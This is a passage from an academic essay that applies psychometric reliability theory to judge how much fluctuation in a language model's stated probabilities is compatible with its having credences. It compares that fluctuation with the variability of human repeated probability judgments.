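Philosophical theories of credence don't give a numerical limit on fluctuation, but psychological testing roughly does. Psychologists have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as anxiety and impulsiveness, with tests whose scores fluctuate. They have rules of thumb for how much fluctuation a useful score can have, and researchers have begun to apply these rules to language models. The rules concern reliability, which depends on both the spread of the readings and how much the things measured differ from one another, so the same spread can meet all the usual standards or none of them.

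### True scores and errors

Classical test theory treats every reading as a sum:

reading = true score + error.

The errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores. A person's true score is the average they would get over all possible administrations of the test, so despite its name, it can be wrong about the world. In the earlier rivers example, the model's true score is its average reading over all equivalent wordings and runs, regardless of which river is longer.

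Because the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up to the variance of the readings. Reliability is the part that comes from true scores:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance).

It follows that the error variance is the total variance times (1 − reliability). Taking square roots gives the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in one reading:

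standard error = total standard deviation × √(1 − reliability).

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, illustrate this with X-ray measurements of how far a lower-back joint bends in six imaginary patients. The measurements are exact for two patients and off by 4 degrees for the other four. They have a variance of 22.4, of which 9.6 comes from real differences between the patients and 12.8 from error. The reliability is 9.6/22.4, or 0.43, and the standard error is √12.8, or about 3.6 degrees.

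In practice nobody knows the true scores, so researchers measure each item several times and estimate reliability from the disagreements. The usual estimate is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. With k readings of each question, its simplest form is

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W),

where W is the average variance among readings of the same question and B is k times the variance of the questions' averages. Noise alone makes the averages differ somewhat, and subtracting W corrects for that. If the questions really had identical true scores, B and W would be about equal and the ICC would be near zero.

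Koo and Li list ten forms of the ICC. For credences, the most important choice is between consistency and absolute agreement. Suppose one wording gives readings of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 for three propositions, and another gives 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. The consistency ICC is 1, because a constant difference between wordings doesn't affect it. The absolute-agreement ICC is 0.95. Absolute agreement is the right form for credences, since 0.50 and 0.60 are different credences even if one wording always adds 0.10. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a gap between them indicates systematic bias. The gap is small in this example because the readings differ much more between propositions than the 0.10 by which they differ between wordings.

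### Rewordings as parallel forms

Psychologists can repeat a measurement by giving people the same test again some weeks later (a retest). They can also use a parallel form, which measures the same thing with different questions, such as a vocabulary test with other words of equal difficulty. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies both ideas to language models, treating a rerun of the identical prompt as a retest and a semantically equivalent prompt as a parallel form.

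A retest is less informative about a model than about a person, because people's moods and attention change over three weeks, whereas repeated runs of one prompt differ mainly through random sampling. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had a model grade 20 short answers twice and got identical scores, so the retest coefficient was 1.000, which a bad grader could also have achieved. Zhu then simulated a grader whose verdicts stayed the same when the wording was repeated but could change when the wording changed. A retest with the same wording would again give 1.000, but grading 210 answers under each of three wordings of the instructions gave an average reliability of 0.865.

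But three wordings are too few to measure this well. In 90% of Zhu's simulated studies, the estimate fell between 0.667 and 0.988, a range that includes both poor and excellent graders. The five river readings are also too few. If readings are normally distributed, five with a standard deviation of 0.06 give a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.17 for the true standard deviation.

Which rewordings count as parallel forms is partly a matter of definition, and Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, propose settling it before the analysis. Under their rule, researchers should average over a feature of the prompt if any version could replace any other and the reported result doesn't name the version. Wording and the order of answer options qualify, but the number of solved examples in the prompt doesn't, since papers report "zero-shot" and "two-shot" accuracy separately. On 2,365 science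 questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no examples in the prompt and lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging would have put Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hidden the reversal. By the same rule, a stated percentage and a betting rate aren't parallel forms, and we should report each with its own spread.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, count a much narrower range of prompts as the same measuring instrument. They tested seven models as graders and varied the instructions only by adding typing errors or line breaks and replacing some words with synonyms. They treat a prompt with whole sentences rewritten as a new instrument, which needs its own reliability test. This is reasonable for someone who will use one fixed prompt to grade thousands of essays. But it seems too permissive for attributing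 credences, for the same reason as the idea that each conversation produces a separate agent. If each rewritten prompt is a new instrument, disagreement between the versions can't count against a credence.

### Where 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 come from

Jum Nunnally's 1978 textbook, which researchers commonly cite for the rule that a reliability of 0.70 is adequate, recommends that level only for the early stages of research, when modest reliability saves time and energy. Nunnally thought 0.80 adequate for basic research. For important decisions about individual people, he called 0.90 the minimum and 0.95 desirable, because even at 0.90 the standard error is √0.1, or almost a third, of the standard deviation of the scores. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) checked what he had written for *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*. In eleven journals from 2000 to 2004, they found 90 citations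 of the book, 40 of them for the 0.70 rule. They conclude that Nunnally never proposed 0.70 as a universal standard, and that he recommended 0.80 for most of the kinds of research that cite him.

Research can tolerate more error because it usually concerns correlations and averages. Error weakens a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

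If two measures each have a reliability of 0.80, a true correlation of 0.50 between them appears as 0.40, which a large enough sample can still detect. But a decision about one person depends on that person's score, and other people's scores don't cancel its error. Testing whether a model's stated confidence generally correlates with its bets is a research use, but determining whether its credence in one proposition is 0.74 or 0.78 is more like making a decision about an individual.

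The formula also helps interpret the mismatch that Ghosh and colleagues found in small Qwen models, where percentages, verbal labels and choices to answer or pass had rank correlations of at most 0.25. If two of these readings express the same credence and differ only through noise, their true correlation is 1, and an observed correlation of 0.25 requires reliabilities of about 0.25 each. This figure is approximate because the formula is for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. So either the readings were extremely noisy or they weren't measuring the same thing.

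The formula can be run backwards to estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the reliabilities. This correction is least trustworthy for the noisiest readings, because estimated reliabilities near zero make the divisor tiny. Li and Ni applied it to two scores for how hard images are for a neural network to classify. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value, which is impossible for a real correlation, and the largest was about 24,000.

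Koo and Li give different cut-offs for the ICC. They call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and anything higher excellent. They add that there are "no standard values for acceptable reliability" and that researchers should judge by the confidence interval, so an ICC of 0.932 with an interval from 0.879 to 0.965 is "good" to "excellent". Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, cite an older convention on which 0.4 is moderate, 0.6 good and 0.8 excellent. A reliability of 0.64 is therefore moderate by Koo and Li's cut-offs but good by the older convention.

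Nunnally offered these numbers as advice on how precisely a trait must be measured for a particular use, assuming that there is a trait to measure. If an anxiety questionnaire has a reliability of 0.60, the sensible response is to write a better questionnaire or ask more questions, not to conclude that the people who filled it in have no degree of anxiety.

### What a spread of 0.06 amounts to

Suppose we ask a model about many propositions, and that its readings for each have a spread of 0.06, as in the river example. The error variance is 0.06², or 0.0036. If the propositions are a varied mixture and the model's true credences in them have a standard deviation of 0.30, the reliability is

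0.30² / (0.30² + 0.06²) = 0.0900 / 0.0936 = 0.96.

This meets even Nunnally's standard for decisions about individuals. Now suppose that all the propositions compare rivers of similar length, so that the true credences have a standard deviation of only 0.08. The reliability is then

0.08² / (0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.0064 / 0.0100 = 0.64,

which is below 0.70. Nothing about the model's answers to any one question has changed. The standard error shows this, because it is 0.306 × √(1 − 0.9615) in one case and 0.100 × √(1 − 0.64) in the other, and both come to 0.06.

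The standard error also determines how far apart two readings of the same proposition are likely to be. Their difference has a standard deviation of 0.06 × √2, or 0.085, so 95% of such differences are smaller than 1.96 × 0.085, or about 0.17. The two river replies that differ most, 0.66 and 0.81, are 0.15 apart, which is within ordinary error. But if a model's credences in two propositions were 0.74 and 0.84, one reading of each would sometimes put them in the wrong order.

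A reliability cut-off of R also limits the spread to √((1 − R)/R) times the standard deviation of the true credences.

| Reliability | Use that Nunnally had in mind | Largest spread if true credences vary by 0.30 | Largest spread if they vary by 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | early research | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | basic research | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | minimum for decisions about individuals | 0.10 | 0.03 |
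| 0.95 | desirable for such decisions | 0.07 | 0.02 |

This is about as close as psychological testing comes to a numerical limit on fluctuation, and the limit varies almost fourfold depending on which other questions we ask. Someone could help a model pass by adding questions with obvious answers. If the model gives half of the propositions a credence near 0 and the other half one near 1, the true credences have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and a spread of 0.06 gives a reliability of 0.99.

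Easy questions can also make the standard error misleading, because readings near 0 and 1 have little room to vary, while the calculation above assumes the same spread everywhere. If the easy half of the questions has a spread of 0.01 and the uncertain half has a spread of 0.084, the average error variance is still 0.0036. The reported standard error of 0.06 is then much too large for the easy questions and too small for the uncertain ones, where the exact credence is of interest. Reporting the standard error separately for different parts of the scale would avoid this.

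Zhu shows that this dependence on the questions can be badly misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against checklists of ten claims. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the model got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. Zhu then computed a common reliability coefficient, which measures whether answers that satisfy one claim on the checklist tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so even a flawless grader would have fallen well below every usual standard. In simulations with the same error rate, the coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the graded answers became more varied. When the error rate rose from 10% to 20% and the answers also became more varied, the coefficient barely changed (0.451 and 0.457).

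Zhu concludes that we can't attribute such a coefficient to the grader alone, and in passing criticizes Choi and colleagues for a similar reading. Choi and colleagues cite Nunnally for a threshold of 0.7, and say that a model with low reliability lacks the fundamental capability to serve as a judge. But their coefficient compares differences in the estimated quality of the graded texts with the uncertainty of those estimates, so it falls when the texts are all about equally good. The same objection applies to a rule that a model lacks credences if its reliability is below 0.7. A model could fall below 0.7 on river questions and exceed it on a mixture of easy and hard ones. Whether it has a credence about the Danube would then depend on what else we asked it, which would be odd.

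### The reliability paradox

Experimental psychologists found a version of this problem in the flanker task, in which people press a key to show which way an arrow points while surrounding arrows point the same way or the opposite way. Opposing arrows slow nearly everyone. Hedge and colleagues had students do this and several similar tasks twice, three weeks apart. Reaction times with matching arrows had an ICC of 0.74 and a standard error of 24 milliseconds. The slowing caused by opposing arrows had an ICC of only 0.40, even though its standard error was smaller, at 15 milliseconds.

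The more precise measure could be the less reliable one because reliability depends on how large the true differences between people are relative to the error. If we ignore overall changes between the two sessions, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds for the students' true reaction times, but only about 12 for the true size of the slowing. Subtracting one reaction time from another removes most of the difference between fast and slow people, and the differences that remain are small relative to the error. An effect that is nearly the same in everyone is easy to replicate but is a poor basis for ranking people. Hedge and colleagues call this the reliability paradox. In another of their tasks, a robust tendency to see large shapes faster than the small ones composing them had an estimated ICC of zero. They stress that such results don't make the tasks invalid.

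The same result can occur with a model's credences. Suppose a model has almost the same credence, about 0.74, in each of twenty propositions about rivers, and reports each with an error of 0.02. The variance among its true credences is practically zero, so the reliability is too, even though every report is very close to the credence. A low ICC can therefore mean that the model has nearly the same credence in everything we asked about. The standard error distinguishes this case from one in which the model's answers are unstable.

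Low reliability can be a problem even when researchers compare groups instead of ranking individuals, because it shrinks the measured differences between groups. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* corrects several papers that concluded it was harmless in such comparisons. If differences are measured in standard deviations, a reliability of 0.64 shrinks a true difference of 1 to √0.64, or 0.8. Measurement error could therefore make the credences of two models, or of one model before and after further training, look more alike than they are.

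### Dividing the variance

A single error term mixes several sources that have different remedies. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates them. Suppose we put the same wordings to a model for every question and run each prompt several times. Each reading is then the sum of an overall average, an effect of the question, an effect of the wording, an effect of that wording on that question, and noise from the run. The wording effect captures, say, a phrase that raises every answer by 0.03. The combined effect of wording and question captures a phrase that raises the answer about the Danube and lowers the one about the Rhine. If we average over w wordings with r runs each, the error variance is

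(wording variance + wording-by-question variance) / w + run variance / (w × r).

Extra runs shrink only the last term, whereas extra wordings shrink both. If runs contribute 0.0025 of the river example's error variance, as supposed earlier, about 0.0011 is left for the two wording terms together. With true credences that vary by 0.08, the results are:

| Readings averaged for each question | Standard error of the average | Reliability of the average |
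|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 run | 0.060 | 0.64 |
| 1 wording, 20 runs | 0.035 | 0.84 |
| 5 wordings, 1 run each | 0.027 | 0.90 |
| 20 wordings, 1 run each | 0.013 | 0.97 |

Five calls with different wordings give a more reliable measurement than twenty with the same wording, even though most of the noise in this example comes from variation between runs. Repeating one wording can't raise the reliability above 0.85, because repetition doesn't average out the effect of that wording.

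When every reading in the average has a new wording, the improvement follows the Spearman–Brown formula. If one reading has a reliability of R, the average of k readings has

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

Averaging over wordings helps us measure a credence. To tell 0.74 from 0.78, for instance, we would need to compare averages over about 18 wordings of each proposition. With that many, ordinary error would produce a gap of 0.04 or more less than 5% of the time. But averaging doesn't make individual answers steadier, so someone who asks the model a single question in a new wording still gets an answer that is typically off by 0.06.

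Averaging enough readings can also produce a reliable score despite almost any instability. If a model has a spread of 0.30, its readings for one proposition would cover most of the scale. If its true scores vary by 0.08, a single reading has a reliability of 0.07, but the average of 127 wordings reaches 0.90. A reliability standard for averages therefore sets no upper limit on spread, as long as the true scores differ at all. Only a standard for single readings sets such a limit, so a reported reliability means little unless we know how many readings went into each score.

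Li and Ni provide the clearest measurements on real models. They gave multiple-choice questions to 15 open models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 32 versions of the prompt that combined four wordings of the instructions, four orders of the answer options, and the presence or absence of solved examples. For every model, a single prompt's reliability as a measure of which questions are hard for that model was at most 0.65. On three of the four sets of questions, averaging all 32 versions raised the reliability to at least 0.91 in every case where a single prompt's reliability was at least 0.2. Li and Ni scored each answer only as right or wrong, which is much coarser than a percentage, so a stated confidence could well be more reliable.

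A credence concerns a single question, and a model can give unsteady answers to individual questions even when its average exam score is very steady. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined the variance of a model's estimated average score on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Terms involving wording made up only 2.7% of that variance, while differences between questions made up about 80%. Wording effects that raise scores on some questions and lower them on others largely cancel in the average, as does noise from repeated runs. Messing notes that on a safety benchmark, run-to-run noise was large for individual items but contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the mean.

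In the safety benchmark, three models judged whether chatbot replies were safe, and the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. A change of wording evidently made some judges stricter and others more lenient, so averaging over the models would hide how much each one responds to wording.

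The amount of variance attributed to prompts also depends on how the prompts differ. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas to prompts, 41% to the choice of model and 11% to variation within a model. For the number of ideas, the figures are 4%, 51% and 34%. Some of these prompts gave the model a persona or restricted the format of its answer, so part of the prompt variance was a proper response to different instructions, and the 36% is not a measure of instability under equivalent wordings.

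Finally, researchers have to decide whose differences count as true variance. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which concerns the brands that models recommend, uses the theory to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions or more models. Its formula treats disagreement between models as error that averaging can reduce. Averaging across models makes sense for finding out what models in general recommend, but we can't measure Claude's credence by averaging in GPT's. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) instead treats the differences between models as the signal, and compares them with the variation from 10 repeated runs and from 30 versions of each prompt. On this approach, the reliability of the river readings would measure how well they distinguish models. If different models' credences about the Danube had a spread of only 0.05, a spread of 0.06 in one model's readings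 would give a reliability of 0.0025/0.0061, or 0.41. The same readings could have a reliability of 0.96 for distinguishing one model's credences in different propositions.

### High reliability without a credence

A very high reliability does not show what the true score measures. A true score is by definition the average over all equivalent measurements, so anything that produces numbers has one. Imagine a program that assigns each pair of rivers a random number between 0 and 1, stores it, and prints it however the user words the question. Its true scores have a standard deviation of about 0.29 and its errors are zero, so its reliability is 1. Yet it has no more of an opinion about rivers than the program that always prints 0.75, whose reliability is undefined because neither its true scores nor its errors vary.

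Lin uses the term "measurement phantoms" for statistical regularities that researchers mistake for psychological phenomena. Following the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues, he holds that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Good reliability statistics do not establish either condition. Lin's earlier article, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2026), therefore requires not only retests and parallel forms, but also evidence about how a model produces its answers and correlations with other measures that ought to reflect the same attribute, before researchers describe the model in psychological terms.

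A related problem is that the formula counts errors shared by every wording as part of the true score. If a model overstates its confidence by 0.20 after every prompt, its readings are perfectly reliable even though each is 0.20 above its credence. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) found shared errors when 16 models rated mathematics lessons from transcripts. The models' ratings agreed with one another more than with those of trained human observers. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error in predicting how much pupils learned. Averaging over more prompts would have removed little of that error, since most of it was the same across prompts.

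Some researchers accept this and claim less. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use words such as "personality" only for systematic patterns in a model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state produces them. They still think that sensitivity to prompts challenges the assumption that traits are stable. If "confidence" is used this way, high reliability across wordings establishes most of what is needed to attribute it, because the word refers only to the pattern. But the random-number program would then have confidence about rivers too, so anyone who means more than that by a credence needs the measurement to depend on what the model has learned about the Danube.

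## How much people's probability judgments vary on repetition

People have credences if anything does, yet they often give a different probability when asked the same question again. How much their answers vary therefore indicates how much instability we already accept when we attribute credences. Standard deviations across repetitions measure this variation better than reliabilities, which also depend on the choice of questions.

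### Three answers to the same question

*A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* (Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) analyses four experiments in which people judged the same probabilities three times. Participants, mostly students at the University of Warwick, typed numbers from 0 to 100 to say how likely, for example, the weather in England was to be icy on a random day, icy and frosty, or icy if it was frosty. In one experiment the questions were about future events instead, such as an early British general election. Each question appeared once in each of three blocks, with the same wording but in a new order. The session took 30 to 40 minutes, so participants had little chance to learn anything relevant between their first and third answers.

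In every experiment, the median standard deviation of repeated answers was at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. (The answers 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 have exactly this standard deviation.) But answers near the middle of the scale varied much more than answers near the ends. Plotted against the mean, the variance forms an inverted U, which Sundh and colleagues describe with the formula

variance = intercept + slope × m(1 − m),

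where m is the mean of a participant's answers to one question. In the first experiment the intercept was −0.026 and the slope 0.372. For a mean of 0.5, the variance is therefore −0.026 + 0.372 × 0.25 = 0.067, and the standard deviation is 0.26. The same calculation for all four experiments gives:

| Questions | Participants | Standard deviation at a mean of 0.5 | Standard deviation at a mean of 0.9 |
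|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, such as icy and frosty | 59 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weather, such as cold and rainy | 84 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Weather, such as snowy and stormy | 69 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Future events | 111 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The figures for the middle of the scale are well above 0.10 partly because the curves describe the average variance, which a few very different answers can raise sharply. Some of those answers were probably slips. In the first experiment each participant answered 120 questions, many of them differing only by a "not", and someone who overlooks a "not" may easily answer 0.2 instead of 0.8.

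### Judging from a few remembered cases

Sundh and colleagues explain the inverted U by supposing that people estimate a probability from a small sample of cases. Asked how likely rain is, they remember or imagine a few days and notice on how many of them it rained. Suppose that each day that comes to mind is rainy with probability p, independently of the others. A single day, counted as 1 if rainy and 0 if dry, has a variance of p(1 − p), so the proportion of rainy days among N of them has a variance of

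p(1 − p) / N.

With p = 0.5 and N = 10, the variance is 0.25/10 = 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.16. Someone who judges this way will answer exactly 0.5 only about a quarter of the time, and below 0.4 or above 0.6 about a third of the time. The variance shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1 because nearly every sample then gives the same result. If it snowed on almost none of the days a person might recall, a sample of ten will usually include no snow.

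The slopes imply even smaller samples, of about three to seven cases per judgment. By comparison, the river readings have a spread of 0.06 around 0.74. A person would need about 53 cases per judgment (0.74 × 0.26 / 0.06²) to be that steady.

A person who judges like this doesn't need to have a precise number in mind before the question comes. Between answers, the person keeps a stock of memories or an ability to imagine cases, along with a tendency for rainy days to come to mind with a certain frequency. We could call that tendency the person's credence. It would be fairly stable and would explain the answers, though no single answer would reveal it exactly. But anyone who thinks a credence has to be a stored number should conclude that these students had no credences about English weather, however sensible their answers were.

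Averaging many answers wouldn't quite recover the tendency either, because people's judgments are usually less extreme than they should be. On the version of the account that Sundh and colleagues favour, the Bayesian sampler, people correct for the small size of their sample. Someone who has drawn one red ball from an urn would be foolish to conclude that all the balls are red. With k rainy days out of N, the person reports

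(k + b) / (N + 2b),

where b is the strength of the correction. For the single red ball, b = 1 gives 2/3. The estimates from the first experiment imply that even an event that occurs in every remembered case gets only 0.92. If rain occurs in 95% of the cases that come to mind, the average answer will be about 0.88, no matter how often we ask.

A rival theory attributes this caution to memory errors, such as sometimes recalling a rainy day as dry or the reverse. Both theories predict the same average answers, but the rival theory predicts an intercept of zero and the Bayesian sampler a negative intercept. The intercept was negative in all four experiments.

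These results count against one simple picture of a stored credence, in which people retrieve a number and add the same amount of noise whatever the number is. When Sundh and colleagues simulated this with a noise of 0.1, the variance was nearly constant except at the very ends of the scale. But they acknowledge that noise in the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), can also produce an inverted U. Noise of 0.8 on that scale can move an answer of 0.50 to 0.69, but 0.95 only to 0.98. If the noise is at least about that large, such a model can also reproduce the negative intercepts. So the repeated answers alone can't rule out that people store a precise number and retrieve it with noise.

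### Twenty versions of one inference

People who are asked the same question in the same words may remember their previous answer. Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* by disguising the repetition. They taught people about systems in which one cause has two possible effects. In an economic version, participants might learn that interest rates are low and the trade deficit is normal, and then judge how likely retirement savings are to be high. The experimenters used the same structure and stated probabilities in five subject areas, including biology and astronomy. Within each area, they could also swap the two effects, or ask for the probability that something was absent and subtract the answer from 1. Each participant thus answered about 20 logically equivalent versions of each of six inferences.

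Kolvoort and colleagues had 29 participants left after excluding people who failed attention checks. They measured variability as the average gap between two of a person's answers to the same kind of inference. This gap ranged from 10.8 percentage points when participants knew the state of one variable to 14.3 when they knew two that pointed in opposite directions. For normally distributed answers, the average gap is 1.13 times the standard deviation, so these figures correspond to standard deviations of roughly 10 to 13 percentage points.

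Answers varied most in the first block, and their variability then stayed about the same. Kolvoort and colleagues take this as a sign that the disguise worked, since people who had noticed the repetition would probably have settled on one answer. The choice among the five topics had no detectable effect on either the average answers or their variability. It could have added variation of another kind, because a claim about interest rates and a claim about biology are different propositions, and people might have had different opinions about them.

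The answers often weren't normally distributed, though. Many people's answers had more than one peak, often including one at exactly 50%. If someone says 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, but the person never answers 0.7. Describing this person as having a credence of 0.7 with some noise would be misleading.

The best-fitting model gives one possible reason for the peak. It assumes that people start from a typical case, in which the cause and both effects are all present or all absent, and imagine further cases by changing one feature at a time. They then base their answer on the few cases that match the question. In a simple form of the model, someone who hasn't imagined any matching case answers 50%, so that answer would reflect a lack of relevant cases rather than a considered judgment that the chances are even.

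### Professionals and consistent choosers

Experts don't always give the same answer when they judge the same case twice. Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals made such repeated judgments under conditions reasonably like their normal work. The studies came mainly from medicine and psychology, meteorology, personnel management and business. Some repeated cases within one session, while others did so after an interval of between a few days and several months. Average reliability differed between fields and between the two kinds of interval, but the studies varied so much in design and quality that Ashton called our knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

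Neither interval isolates the noise in a judgment. Within one session, professionals may remember their earlier answers. After several months they are less likely to remember them, but they may have learned something and changed their minds for good reason.

Research on whether people's choices are consistent might seem to provide stronger evidence that people are unstable. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) had people divide hypothetical sums of money between themselves and their best friend. The exchange rate changed from trial to trial, so a pound given up could bring the friend more or less than a pound. A participant's choices are consistent if some stable ranking of the outcomes could explain them all. They scored how closely each participant met this standard, then repeated the task with the same people. In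 the first two studies, with 53 and 148 participants, the intraclass correlations between scores from the two rounds ranged from 0.28 to 0.64. The correlations between scores from different ways of presenting the same kind of choice, such as a diagram or a slider, ranged from 0.07 to 0.41.

Most participants were highly consistent and their scores differed little from one another, so the low correlations seem to be another case of the reliability paradox. Letting people revise some of their choices, which should have removed careless mistakes, didn't raise the reliability. Assuming that everyone was average predicted a person's second score about twice as well as that person's own first score did. Nitsch and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliability was low because people differed too little from one another, not because their individual choices were too noisy. On theories that define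 credence through preferences, these results give fairly good support for attributing credences to people, because most people's choices come close to fitting a stable set of preferences. The low correlations don't prove that people are as unstable as an erratic model.

### How finely forecasters' probabilities can be rounded

People's probabilities can also be informative in fine detail, even though they vary. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, studied 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made about world politics between 2011 and 2015. A typical question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale into equal bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin, and calculated how much this increased the squared error. Three bins correspond roughly to low, moderate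 and high confidence, and two bins correspond to little more than "likely" and "unlikely". The table gives the median increase across questions.

| Forecasters | 7 bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

For most people, then, accuracy hardly changes if we round each forecast to the midpoint of one of seven equal bins, which can move it by up to 0.07. Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lose much more accuracy, partly because their errors were small to begin with and partly because rounding does more harm near 0 and 1. If a superforecaster gives an event a probability of 0.01 and it doesn't happen, moving the forecast to 0.07 increases the squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0049. Rounding raised superforecasters' error by an average of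 86% for forecasts in the two outermost bins, but by only 1.8% for those between 0.43 and 0.56. Near the middle of the scale, where repeated judgments vary most, fine distinctions add very little accuracy even for the best forecasters.

A forecast can be informative to within a few hundredths even if the forecaster couldn't reproduce it that closely, so the rounding test doesn't measure how much forecasts vary on repetition. Suppose that people's forecasts scatter around their credences with a standard deviation of 0.10. The noise makes each forecast less informative, but over thousands of questions, forecasts of 0.78 will still come from slightly higher credences, on average, than forecasts of 0.74. Rounding them to the same value loses that information. We could run the same test on language models by rounding their stated confidence and seeing how much accuracy is lost.

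Forecasters also round their answers. About three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of 0.05. Rounding can hide small fluctuations, because someone whose estimate drifts between 0.73 and 0.77 may say 0.75 every time. A model that reports 0.73 one day and 0.77 the next could look less steady than this person even if its estimates vary no more.

### The same curve in language models

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reports the same inverted U in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2, all of which are now old. The questions were about the weather in England and political events, much as in the human experiments. Each model received each prompt five times, in identical words, at a temperature of 1. In all four models, answers near 0.5 varied more than answers near 0 or 1. The larger models' answers varied less than the smaller models'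 and were less drawn towards the middle.

Zhu and Griffiths found a second resemblance by combining answers that ought to cancel. For any two events A and B,

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

If every answer is drawn towards the middle, as the Bayesian sampler implies, each contains a small constant d. This sum adds two answers and subtracts one, so it should average d instead of zero. Sums that add and subtract equal numbers of answers should still average zero, and sums that add two more answers than they subtract should average 2d. People's answers follow this pattern, and the models' answers did too.

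Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training a network to predict the next word may lead it to do something like Bayesian inference, which would explain both resemblances. This is a conjecture, and the inverted U supports it only weakly, because the variance of answers between 0 and 1 with mean m cannot exceed m(1 − m). The variance therefore has to fall to zero at the ends, whatever process produces the answers. A model that replies with a number straight away also doesn't draw ten remembered cases and count them. Its answers vary because of token sampling, so the number of cases we would infer from them depends on the temperature. The human sampling account is a closer analogy for models that reason before they answer. Smolin and Wilder found that about half the variance was associated with the stretch of reasoning, which is rather like the effect of different memories coming to mind.

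### If people vary this much, can models have credences too?

We credit people with credences even though their repeated answers typically vary by about 0.10, and often by more near the middle of the scale. It seems to follow that a model whose answers vary no more than that may have credences too. This is quite a strong argument that such variation doesn't rule out a credence. Anyone who sets the limit at 0.05 must either say that most of the students in these experiments had no credence about whether it will rain in England, or explain why models should meet a stricter standard.

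The comparison with people is much weaker as an argument that models do have credences, since a program that always prints 0.75 is steadier than any person but has none. We believe that people have credences mostly because of other evidence. Someone who says that rain is 70% likely may also take an umbrella, move a picnic indoors and be mildly surprised by a clear sky. If she says 60% an hour later, we have good reason to treat the difference as noise, because the rest of her behaviour still fits one opinion. With a model we may have little besides the numbers it reports, so the same variation removes a larger share of the evidence. This is a good reason to be less confident that a model has a credence. But it doesn't show that a model's credence has to be steadier than a person's, and researchers can collect some of the missing evidence by checking whether the model's choices and inferences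 fit its reports.

In everyday life we say that someone thinks it will probably rain, or is about 70% sure, but hardly ever that her credence is 0.74. The repetition data justify this caution, because with a standard deviation of 0.10, two answers from the same person can easily differ by 0.2, and 95% of the differences are below about 0.28. The comparison with people therefore supports attributing rough credences to models that are about equally variable. It doesn't support treating a single reading from such a model as accurate to two decimal places, since we couldn't treat a person's answer that way either.

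Memory makes people's judgments look steadier than they are. If a person repeats her previous answer half the time and otherwise works it out afresh, the measured variance is half what it would be without memory. A measured standard deviation of 0.10 would then mean that her fresh judgments have a standard deviation of about 0.14. Separate conversations with a model have no such memory, at least by default, so comparing the two figures directly makes the model look less stable relative to people than it is. Correcting for memory therefore strengthens the parity argument.

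Memory makes repeat testing harder, but it can also give people steady opinions. Someone who works out an answer, remembers it and keeps relying on it has a steady opinion, even if the original estimate depended heavily on chance, whereas a model that works out a new answer in every conversation doesn't acquire one. Theories that identify belief with stable dispositions can count this as a real difference between the person and the model, even when their first answers vary equally.

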